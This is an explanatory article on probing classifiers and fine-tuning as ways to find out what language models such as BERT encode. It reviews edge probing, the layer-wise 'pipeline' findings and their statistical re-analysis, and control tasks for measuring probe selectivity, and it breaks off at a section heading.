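# Probing classifiers and whether fine-tuning sets an upper bound on what a model's representations encode

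## What do representation, probe and fine-tuning mean?

Probing and fine-tuning are two ways of finding out what a trained neural network has learned. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a noun is the subject of its clause, from the network's internal activations. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training the network's own weights on a new task. Researchers use both methods to investigate whether a network lacks a piece of information or only fails to show it, since its ordinary output often leaves this unclear.

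Suppose we ask a language model for the grammatical role of *onion* in "The onion chopped the chef", and it wrongly answers "object". This error has two possible explanations. Perhaps nothing inside the model marks the onion as the one doing the chopping, or perhaps its internal activations do mark the role, but the model fails later, when it has to turn those activations into an answer about grammar.

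*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) measured a gap of the second kind for a different property, the emphasis that a reader puts on each word of an audiobook. Software used the recording to assign each word one of three levels of emphasis. A probe on the activations of Qwen3.8 27B, an openly available language model, predicted the right level for 66.7% of words from the text alone. When asked, the same model got 58.6% right, and 62.0% with 500 worked examples in the prompt, which is no better than a lookup table that gives each word its most common label.

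The gap can be far larger. For rhetorical parallelism, *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 out of 1 for a probe on a small Llama model and 0.18 for the same model when prompted. The gap disappeared on stories with analogous plots, where probes and prompted open models both scored near 0.35.

### Layers, tokens and representations

A language model does most of its learning during pretraining, when it predicts missing text over a very large corpus. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the probing literature, predicts words hidden from its input. GPT-2 and the chat models that came after it predict the next piece of text. Subjects and objects aren't labeled during pretraining, so whatever these models encode about grammatical role is there because it helped with prediction.

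Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that at first depends only on the token and its position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. BERT and most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds two things to the vectors it receives:

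h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the token vectors after layer ℓ. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the formula in this form, which leaves out some rescaling steps.

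A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes at a given layer for an input, or for one token of it. In BERT-base, the word *onion* has thirteen representations, one before the first layer and one after each of the twelve layers. The first is nearly the same whether *onion* is the subject or the object of *chopped*, but later ones can differ because attention has mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. When researchers want one vector for a whole sentence, they average the token vectors or use the final token's vector.

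### How a probe works

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, built a probe for the property in the onion example. They ran sentences from treebanks, collections of text with annotated grammatical structure, through BERT and GPT-2 and collected the representation of each noun at every layer. They froze both networks, so the weights did not change during the experiment. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier on 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns. The classifier received only the noun's vector and had to output "subject" or "object". Any such experiment ends with a test on held-out examples, because a classifier can memorize its training examples.

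Their test separated nouns in expected roles from nouns in unexpected ones. A chef is a likely subject of *chopped* and an onion a likely object, so the word alone often indicates the role, and the probe did well on such nouns from the earliest layers. For nouns in unexpected roles, the probe predicted the wrong role from the early layers and became accurate only in later ones. In those later layers, it also handled pairs of sentences in which the researchers had swapped subject and object, so that the same noun had a different role in each.

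When the researchers shuffled sentences even slightly, moving no word more than two places, the probes' accuracy on the unexpected nouns fell to about chance. So the later layers encode something about grammatical role that doesn't come from vocabulary alone. At least a basic form of this finding holds for newer models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes probes that recover a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy, in one set-up from a large language model's vector for the closing full stop.

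The simplest probe is linear. For a representation h it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b, and nothing else, so as to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With two classes, the prediction switches where

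(w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0

with w₁ and w₂ the two rows of W. This is the equation of a flat surface cutting the 768-dimensional space in two. A linear probe therefore finds grammatical role only if subjects lie mostly on one side of some such surface and objects on the other.

A probe with a hidden layer puts a nonlinear step in between:

p = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The function σ is simple and often just replaces negative numbers with zero, but it lets the probe draw bent or curved boundaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues used a probe of this kind with 64 hidden units. On BERT-base, such a probe has about 49,000 trainable numbers, compared with 1,538 for a linear probe on the same two classes.

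Belinkov (2021) describes probing in general terms in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method. The original model is a function f, its representation of an input x at layer l is f_l(x), and the probe is a second function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The probe's score depends on g, f, the data used to train f, and the labelled data used to train and test g. Reporting only that a model "scores 90%" on grammatical role therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the score.

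### Where probing came from and where it stands

Belinkov dates the first studies of this type to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with one tiny reversal on the way, although training does not directly push the intermediate layers to separate the classes. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested vectors of Wikipedia sentences for three basic properties: length, whether a given word occurs,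 and which of two words comes first. Their probe recovered word order in 91% of cases from the largest vectors of a network trained to reproduce its input. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended the list to ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each, including the tense of the main verb, the depth of the syntax tree and whether someone had swapped two clauses.

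Barez and colleagues say probing was at its height between 2016 and 2019, but in late 2026 they still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing representations. Linear probes have decoded properties well beyond grammar, including truthfulness and coordinates in space and time, according to *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a truth probe, built by Bürger and colleagues in 2024, that classified test statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Sparse autoencoders, a newer method that splits activations into many components without using labels, do not consistently beat simple linear classifiers on probing tasks, according to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026). Probes also take little compute, because a researcher can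 run a simple one on every layer while the model stays frozen (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Barez and colleagues recommend them for early detection and for generating hypotheses that other experiments then test.

### Fine-tuning and how much it may change

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network and usually adds a new head, which is a small output layer for the new task (different from the "attention heads" inside a transformer). The head often has the same formula as a linear probe. Training on labelled examples then changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. The researcher chooses which weights may change, and the options form a scale. The figures below are for BERT-base and a two-class task.

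| Variant | What training may change | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | the new output layer | 1,538 |
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | the head and the constants that the layers add | about 100,000 |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | the head and a restricted correction to two matrices per layer, here of rank 8 | about 300,000 |
| All weights | everything | about 110 million |

Training only the head is the same procedure as training a linear probe on the final representation, but the purpose of a probe is to measure what the representation encodes rather than to solve the task.

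Bias-only tuning reaches into the network but leaves its matrices alone. Where part of a layer computes Wx + b, only b moves. A low-rank update does change the matrix, but within a tight limit. It replaces W by

W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. A full matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries. With r = 8, the two thin matrices together have 12,288, and the correction can shift the output of that matrix along at most eight directions. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction and could in principle rewrite every layer.

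Fine-tuning tends to score higher than a linear probe on the same model. On the three levels of emphasis, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 64.6% from a linear probe on frozen BERT-base and 68.5% after fine-tuning it. The pattern also holds in image recognition, where *Head2Toe* (2022) offers a possible reason, which is that the intermediate layers may contain useful information that the last layer has dropped and that fine-tuning can recover. If so, the extra points come at least partly from information the network already computed. They could equally come from the labelled examples. The score after training does not show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability the pretrained model already had or taught it a new one.

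### What "encoded" can mean

Researchers mean different things when they say that a representation "encodes" a property. Belinkov found that they describe good probe results in terms of quality, readability, extractability or usability, often without defining these terms. Using three separate words avoids most of the confusion.

A property is present in a representation if some procedure, however complicated, could recover it from the vector. It is accessible if a classifier of a stated, limited kind can recover it, so a property may be accessible to a probe with a hidden layer but not to a linear probe. It is used if the network's later computation depends on it, so that removing it would change what the network does.

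Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information being present and being accessible by printing a photograph of a lion next to the raw computer code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. The information is used if it affects what the person does, such as running away.

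Information that is accessible or used must also be present, but it can be accessible without being used. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information, which earlier layers computed for some purpose and later layers never use, but which a probe can still detect. A network may also use information that no linear probe can find, because its later layers are nonlinear.

Researchers have drawn conclusions from both the success and the failure of each method. If a probe succeeds, they infer that the representation encodes the property. For example, Conneau and colleagues wrote that a successful tense classifier means that the network stores "readable tense information" in its vectors. If a probe fails, they infer that the property is missing. Adi and colleagues made this their basic premise, but immediately softened it to "not encoded in a useful way", given how people are likely to use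 the vectors. For the model that called the onion an object, a successful probe would suggest that the representation encoded the onion's role and the error arose later, while a failed probe would suggest that the representation did not encode the role.

Fine-tuning invites similar inferences. If a little fine-tuning makes the model good at naming grammatical roles, one may infer that it learned the ability in pretraining and fine-tuning only elicited it. If the model stays bad at the task even after full fine-tuning, one may infer that it lacks the representations the task needs. Such a failure looks like the strongest available evidence of absence, because a probe can only use the activations as they are, while fine-tuning can change the whole network to extract the information. On that reasoning, performance after fine-tuning sets an upper bound on what the pretrained representations encode.

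## What did probes find in BERT, and has the result held up?

The best-known inference from a probe's success dates from 2019, when three researchers reported that BERT represents the steps of traditional language-processing software in roughly the same order. BERT had learned from raw text, and nobody had built those steps into it.

The traditional software was a chain of separate programs, each relying on the output of earlier ones. Given "Mary Smith joined Acme because she liked the pay", a part-of-speech tagger first marked *joined* as a verb and *pay* as a noun. A parser used those tags to work out the grammar, such as that *Mary Smith* is the subject of *joined*. Later programs recognized Mary Smith as a person and Acme as an organization (entity recognition), worked out who did what to whom (semantic role labeling), and linked *she* back to Mary Smith (coreference resolution).

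Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object that the field never held to such a strict order for long. The pioneers of machine translation wanted each stage to pass unresolved ambiguities on to the next. The strict view dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its proponents qualified it almost at once. Still, a rough ordering from simple to complex yields a testable prediction about BERT, that part of speech should become accessible in lower layers than coreference.

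### Edge probing

Testing that prediction requires a probe that works the same way for every stage. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) built one. They called the method edge probing because it treats a sentence's annotations as a graph and has the probe label one edge at a time. The researcher supplies one or two spans (stretches of neighboring tokens), and the probe outputs a label. The probe doesn't have to find the spans itself, so its scores are not comparable with those of a complete parser or coreference system.

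The suite has eight tasks. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe found. The "words alone" column comes from a probe on the context-free word vectors of ELMo, a network slightly older than BERT.

| Task | Example of spans and label | Words alone | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *brand* in "a global brand": noun | 90 | 97 |
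| Constituents | "is a global brand": verb phrase | 69 | 87 |
| Dependencies | *Atmosphere*, *fun* in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject | 80 | 95 |
| Entities | *Disney*: organization | 92 | 96 |
| Semantic roles | *pushed*, *John* in "Mary pushed John": the one pushed | 74 | 92 |
| Coreference | *Disney* and a later *it*: same thing | 75 | 91 |
| Proto-roles (two datasets) | *pushed*, *Mary*: aware of what she is doing | 80 and 82 | 86 and 84 |
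| Relations | *burst*, *pressure*: effect and cause | 58 | 82 |

BERT's weights stay frozen. The probe pools the vectors inside each span into a single vector and passes the result through a small network with a hidden layer, so it isn't a linear probe. It receives only the vectors inside the spans. For "Mary pushed John", it gets the vectors of *pushed* and *John* but not that of *Mary*, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT's attention has already put that information into those two vectors.

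The "words alone" column shows that a probe without access to the rest of the sentence already scores 90 on part of speech and 92 on entities, since most words nearly always belong to the same category. Context raises scores far more for constituents, dependencies and relations. On a separate set of coreference sentences, where grammar does not settle which noun a pronoun refers to, Tenney, Xia and colleagues got only 61 ± 6 from BERT-large, against 54 from the word vectors.

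They also compared two ways of giving BERT's representations to the probe. A blend of all layers beat the top layer (joined to the initial token vectors) by one to three points on average, which suggested that the most useful information was somewhere in the middle layers. The obvious follow-up was to find which layers were most useful for each task.

### Two measures of where a task is solved

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reused the eight tasks and located each one with two different measures.

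For the center of gravity, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers:

m = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ), for ℓ = 0 to L

Here h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, with layer 0 as the initial token vector, and γ is a single scaling number. The weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts them together with the probe, on the assumption that layers with more information about the task will end up with more weight. The center of gravity is the average layer under those weights:

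center of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

The expected layer comes from a series of probes. One probe receives only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, the next layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the full network. Each probe's score minus the score of the probe before it gives the gain from adding a layer:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), for ℓ = 1 to L

An invented network with four layers shows how the two measures behave. Suppose these are the results for a tagging task and a relations task:

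| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tagging, score using layers up to this one | 80 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Relations, mixing weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Relations, score using layers up to this one | 60 | 66 | 69 | 71 | 73 |

Tagging has a center of gravity of 0×0.1 + 1×0.4 + 2×0.3 + 3×0.1 + 4×0.1 = 1.7. Its gains of 10, 4, 1 and 0 add up to 15, so its expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 15 = 21/15 = 1.4.

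For relations, the center of gravity is 0.2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 2.0. The gains are 6, 3, 2 and 2, so the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 6 + 8) / 13 = 2.0. Relations come after tagging on both measures.

### The order in BERT

For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported these values:

| Task | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
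| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" describes the tasks as following "a natural progression" from part of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. The expected layers fit that description well. Entities are slightly out of place if entity recognition is supposed to come after parsing, but the classical pipeline had no firm order for those two steps.

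The centers of gravity fit the expected order less well. Part of speech is lowest and coreference highest, but constituents, entities, semantic roles and dependencies lie within 0.7 of a layer of each other, with dependencies after semantic roles. Proto-roles and relations, which should come late, are below constituents. One explanation is that the weights for these two tasks were close to equal across layers, and equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a center of gravity of 12.

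Averages over thousands of examples can hide what happens in a single sentence, so "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" also tracked individual predictions from layer to layer. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes identified *toronto* as the thing being smoked (that is, beaten) by layers 2 to 3. Its entity label changed from a place to an organization, the sports team, over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role was therefore settled before the entity type, which is supposedly simpler to determine. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where *China Today* is a broadcaster, the probes labeled *today* as a date in the early layers. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and the entity type to organization in layers 4 to 5. The probes then identified the broadcaster as the one doing the blacking out over layers 6 to 9.

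The tagging and entity decisions in *china today* came before the semantic role, as in a pipeline, but the order was reversed in the *toronto* sentence. Tenney, Das and Pavlick concluded that the pipeline order holds on average and that BERT can revise low-level decisions using high-level information, which a strict pipeline cannot do. Two sentences can't show how common such revisions are. The role of *toronto* became accessible before its new entity label, but that doesn't show that the role caused the change.

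The paper also warns that a probe may miss a pattern that is in the network, and that it cannot show what role the patterns it does find may play in the computation.

Two other studies from the same year had similar findings. In one of them, *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) tested each layer of BERT-base separately on the ten sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues. They reported that the lowest layers capture surface properties, the middle layers syntax and the highest layers meaning. They also found that BERT needed deeper layers to match a verb with its subject when the two were far apart.

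John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe tested for whole parse trees instead of individual labels. It learns a matrix B, and nothing else, so that the quantity

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

comes as close as possible to the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's parse tree. From layer 15 of BERT-large, the trees reconstructed from these distances contained 82.5% of the correct links, compared with 48.9% for simply linking each word to its neighbor. That is good evidence that a linear transformation of a middle layer makes syntax accessible. It has little to say about whether syntax comes before meaning.

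### Did the numbers support a pipeline?

Niu and colleagues went back to the published numbers and tested statistically what the earlier researchers had judged mostly by eye.

The claim of Jawahar and colleagues held up least well. The two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, peaked early, at layers 3 and 4, and the three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9. But four of the five semantic tasks peaked in the same range as the syntactic ones, and only the fifth, spotting an out-of-place word, peaked at the top. Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the tasks' best layers followed the order surface, syntactic, semantic. τ was 0.596 over all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

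Identifying the best layer for a task tells us less than it seems to. For the tense task, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to justify calling either one "the tense layer."

Across the eight edge-probing tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), but the center of gravity barely did (r = 0.319, p = 0.44).

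The failure is less serious than it looks, because with only eight tasks a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The low figure is also mostly due to proto-roles and relations, the two tasks with nearly equal weights. Without them, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.87 for the other six tasks. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also left those two tasks out of their "natural progression".

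Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, pointed out another problem with mixing weights. The probe receives each layer's vector h(ℓ) multiplied by its weight s(ℓ), so training can raise a layer's weight merely to compensate for very short vectors. In XLNet, a contemporary of BERT, the initial token vectors are far shorter than the rest, and an earlier study had taken their large weight to mean that XLNet relied on them for coreference. BERT's vectors keep about the same length from layer to layer, so the distortion is smaller, though Fayyaz and colleagues thought that even small differences might affect the conclusions.

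That leaves the expected layer, with its 0.933, as the main support for the pipeline. Niu and colleagues called it "uninterpretable", and the invented relations task above helps to explain why. Its expected layer was 2.0, but its largest gain came from layer 1, as it did for tagging. Smaller gains from all the later layers raised the average to 2.0. A task with its entire gain at layer 2 would also have an expected layer of 2.0. In a 24-layer network, a task that improves by the same amount at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, higher than any task in the BERT table, although its gain is not concentrated at any layer.

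According to Niu and colleagues, this happened with coreference, proto-roles and relations, whose gains were too spread out to have a location. They suggested "layer torque" as a better name for the measure, since a gain counts for more the further up it occurs, like a weight on a longer lever. One point gained at layer 20 adds as much to the sum as twenty points at layer 1. They also found that the unevenness of each task's gains correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = −0.869, p = 0.005), and that tasks at the end of the pipeline had the most evenly spread gains.

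They also called it a fallacy to average layer numbers, arguing that layers have an order but no fixed distance between them. This objection seems weaker, because a layer number is a count of processing steps, and an average number of steps is at least meaningful. When they replaced the averages with ranks, the correlation with the pipeline was still −0.793 (p = 0.02). The negative sign means that later tasks had relatively more of their gains in higher layers. They stressed that the correlation with spread was stronger, at −0.869, but with eight tasks the difference is too small to be conclusive.

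The position of the largest gains is harder to reconcile with a pipeline. For all eight tasks, the gain peaked in the first four layers of BERT-large, and for six of them it peaked in the first layer. In a pipeline, coreference resolution would start only after parsing and semantic role labeling had finished, so most of its improvement should come in late layers. Instead, every task improved sharply in the early layers, and some continued to improve for longer. Niu and colleagues argued that the data are equally compatible with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

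The gains are also an imperfect measure of information. Each probe in the series can use everything the previous one could plus one more layer, so its score should never go down, but it often did. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute this to overfitting, with the extra layer supplying distracting features. That is plausible, but it means that Δ(ℓ) reflects how well the probe trains as well as what the layer contains.

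### GridLoc

To get around these problems, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc. It learns a separate set of weights for each sentence, over both token positions and layers, whereas Tenney, Das and Pavlick had used one set of layer weights for the whole dataset. Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on BERT-base for the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used, with 20 random starting points and 30 rounds of training each.

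The layer results agreed with the re-analysis. The correlation with the surface-syntactic-semantic order was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic ones alone. The layer with the most weight also varied with the random starting point and from sentence to sentence, where the standard deviation was about a layer or more for most tasks. On the task of detecting two swapped words, one run had a cluster of sentences that relied mainly on layer 12, and another run had no such cluster.

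Token positions were much steadier. For most sentences the probe put its weight on the same token at every layer, usually for a good linguistic reason. For tense it was the verb or its ending, for subject number the subject noun, and for swapped clauses the conjunction between them. The one exception was predicting syntax tree depth, where prepositions got the most weight around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7. The pipeline account doesn't predict this gap, because it places all parts of speech in the same stage.

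GridLoc treats a large attention weight as a sign that the token or layer matters, a disputed assumption similar to the one behind mixing weights. Niu and colleagues also did not run it on the edge-probing tasks, so its results are stronger evidence against Jawahar and colleagues than against Tenney, Das and Pavlick. Still, they show that one run of one probe is not enough to assign a task to a layer.

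### Long and difficult examples

These comparisons all assume that a task's position among the layers depends on the kind of task, but it could equally depend on which examples are in the dataset.

Differences in difficulty can cause this. Papadimitriou and colleagues' probe for grammatical role needed later layers for unlikely subjects, such as an onion that chops something, than for likely ones. Most nouns in ordinary text have likely roles, so the probe would find grammatical role near the bottom of the network on a dataset of ordinary sentences and higher up on a dataset of odd ones, although the task is the same.

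Another factor is distance. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) examined context length, the distance between the first and last token of the spans the probe must label. They repeated the expected-layer analysis on BERT-base for seven of the tasks, leaving out part of speech, and sorted the test examples by length. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. This fits the earlier finding on subjects far from their verbs. BERT seems to need more layers to combine information from distant words, whatever the task.

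Differences in span length can reverse the order of two tasks' expected layers. Slobodkin and colleagues found that dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths. But when they compared only dependencies spanning nine tokens or more with only entities spanning three to five, dependencies had the higher expected layer. Entities are short and dependencies can be long, so a dataset can produce this misleading order unintentionally.

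Entities also came before dependencies in the original BERT-large table. If context length explains that too, controlling for it moves this pair closer to the classical order. Context length is a reason to distrust the measured order, but not evidence against the pipeline in particular.

By varying the mix of lengths for each task separately, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. That number has become shorthand for the unreliability of layer-wise probing, though even extreme mixtures could not produce more than 96% of the rankings. When they more realistically gave both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths, one gap between expected layers shrank by 86% and another grew more than fiftyfold. The fiftyfold increase amounted to only 1.24 layers, so the original gap was close to zero. For some pairs the order reversed. Small differences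 in expected layer are evidently unreliable, though large ones may hold up.

### Other models and newer ones

Much of what probes found in BERT could be a product of how Google trained that one network. Results from closely related models are mixed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, a 2020 study of a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, found roughly the same pipeline in both, but the most informative layers were consistently lower in the multilingual model. After a closer look at part-of-speech tagging, the study also rejected the idea that the pipeline is neatly ordered.

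Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA, two models of the same size trained on different tasks. XLNet predicts words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA detects words that another network has swapped in. They probed each layer separately to avoid using mixing weights, and scored it by how much its representations helped to compress the labels. In all three models, the scores rose towards the middle layers and fell again at the end. But linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suspected that this reflects the training task. BERT and XLNet have to predict specific words, so their last layers may drop some of the context built up earlier, whereas ELECTRA needs context through the last layer to detect words that don't fit. If they are right, the depth at which a probe succeeds depends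 partly on what the network has to produce.

The models in wide use since then are much larger and predict text from left to right. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, which *walk* and *walked* share) and its inflection (which *walked* and *jumped* share). Linear probes recovered the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers and then did steadily worse, falling from 90% to 30% in the most extreme English case. Probes with a hidden layer declined less, so some of the information was still present in the later layers but less accessible to a linear probe. By contrast, linear probes recovered inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer of nearly every model.

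The same contrast appeared in all six languages tested, in models with and without instruction training. Word identity comes first and then gives way to other information, as in a pipeline, but inflection has no stage of its own, whereas a traditional pipeline would handle it early and pass on the result.

*Echoes of BERT*, another version of the study, adds eight English tasks closer to the original suite. Li and Subramani report there that the broad ordering persists in modern models, with syntax in early layers, semantics and entities in the middle, and discourse later.

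*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives the widest view, systematically reviewing 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in transformer language models. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered the syntactic information they were looking for, though publication bias may inflate that figure. The 56 that reported where probes worked best most often named the middle layers. They typically described syntax as stronger in those layers but not confined to them, and they disagreed on where "middle" ends and "upper" begins. Graichen and colleagues favor describing the layers as gradual, overlapping stages rather than a strict pipeline.

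The evidence in the review is also narrow. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles.

### What is left of the pipeline

The rough ordering of linguistic information across BERT's layers has held up. Surface properties, such as which words a sentence contains, are most accessible near the bottom of the network, and syntax is most accessible around the middle. Different research groups have found this pattern with different probes, and the newer models that researchers have checked show at least the same general tendency. Coreference probably becomes accessible in later layers than part of speech on average, although some of that gap arises because coreference links words that are farther apart.

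The more specific claims have held up less well. Nobody has shown that syntax and semantics occupy separate layers in BERT, and the best attempts to separate them by depth found almost no difference. The layer associated with a task also changes with the sentences, the random initialization and the pretraining method. A difference between expected layers of 5.69 and 4.64 can't be attributed to BERT until someone has compared them on matched examples.

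The word "pipeline" implies that later stages use the results of earlier ones, but none of these experiments tested that. A probe can find part of speech at layer 3 and coreference at layer 9 even if BERT didn't use part of speech to compute coreference. To test whether it did, researchers have to remove the part-of-speech information and see what the network can no longer do.

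## Has a successful probe read the representation or learned the task itself?

Asking whether BERT uses part-of-speech information makes sense only if the probes found that information in BERT. A high score doesn't show that they did, because a probe learns from its labeled examples as well as from the representation. Even if the vectors only identified each word, a probe with enough capacity could memorize that *chef* is a noun and *chopped* a verb. It would get most tags right, as the probes on context-free word vectors did, but its score would tell us very little about what grammatical information BERT encodes.

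In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

### Control tasks

Their method gives the probe a second task with made-up answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they took the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a large annotated collection of English text, and drew one at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary. Tags that are common in real text were also common in the draw. If *chef* happens to draw the tag for past-tense verbs, then every *chef* in the corpus counts as a past-tense verb, whatever the sentence. With C(v) as the tag drawn for word v, the correct control label for the i-th word of a sentence is

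yᵢ = C(xᵢ)

Nothing about English predicts C. To get the label right, the probe has to work out from the vector which word it has been given and recall the tag for that word. It can do so in new sentences but not for new words, where it can only guess. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo:

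| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

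For part of speech, the linear probe has a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The larger probe is only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task is no reason to think that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe also memorized a good deal, since it got 71% of the random tags right.

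In the dependency task, the probe picks out each word's head, the word it attaches to in the parse tree. The random version assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe, which has no hidden layer, scores each pair of words with a single matrix. Adding a hidden layer gains 3.3 points on the real task, but the probe then does better on the random task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang still thought that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax trees, in which case a larger probe is worth using if the researcher limits its capacity.

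The usual way of doing that is dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, but it left the selectivity of the 1,000-unit tagging probe at about 4. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang got the same result with a linear probe, 97.2 against 96.6. But on the control task the probe scored 71.2 from the first layer and 65.2 from the second, so the second layer has the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Their explanation is that word identity helps with tagging and is easier to recover near the input. Something similar could be happening in BERT, where Tenney, Das and Pavlick located part of speech near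 the bottom of the network.

This is still a hypothesis, because the control task shows that memorizing is easier from the first layer, not that the tagging probe memorized more there. The reversal also doesn't hold for the bilinear dependency probe, where the second layer is about five points less accurate and slightly less selective (6.2 against 6.7).

### What selectivity penalizes

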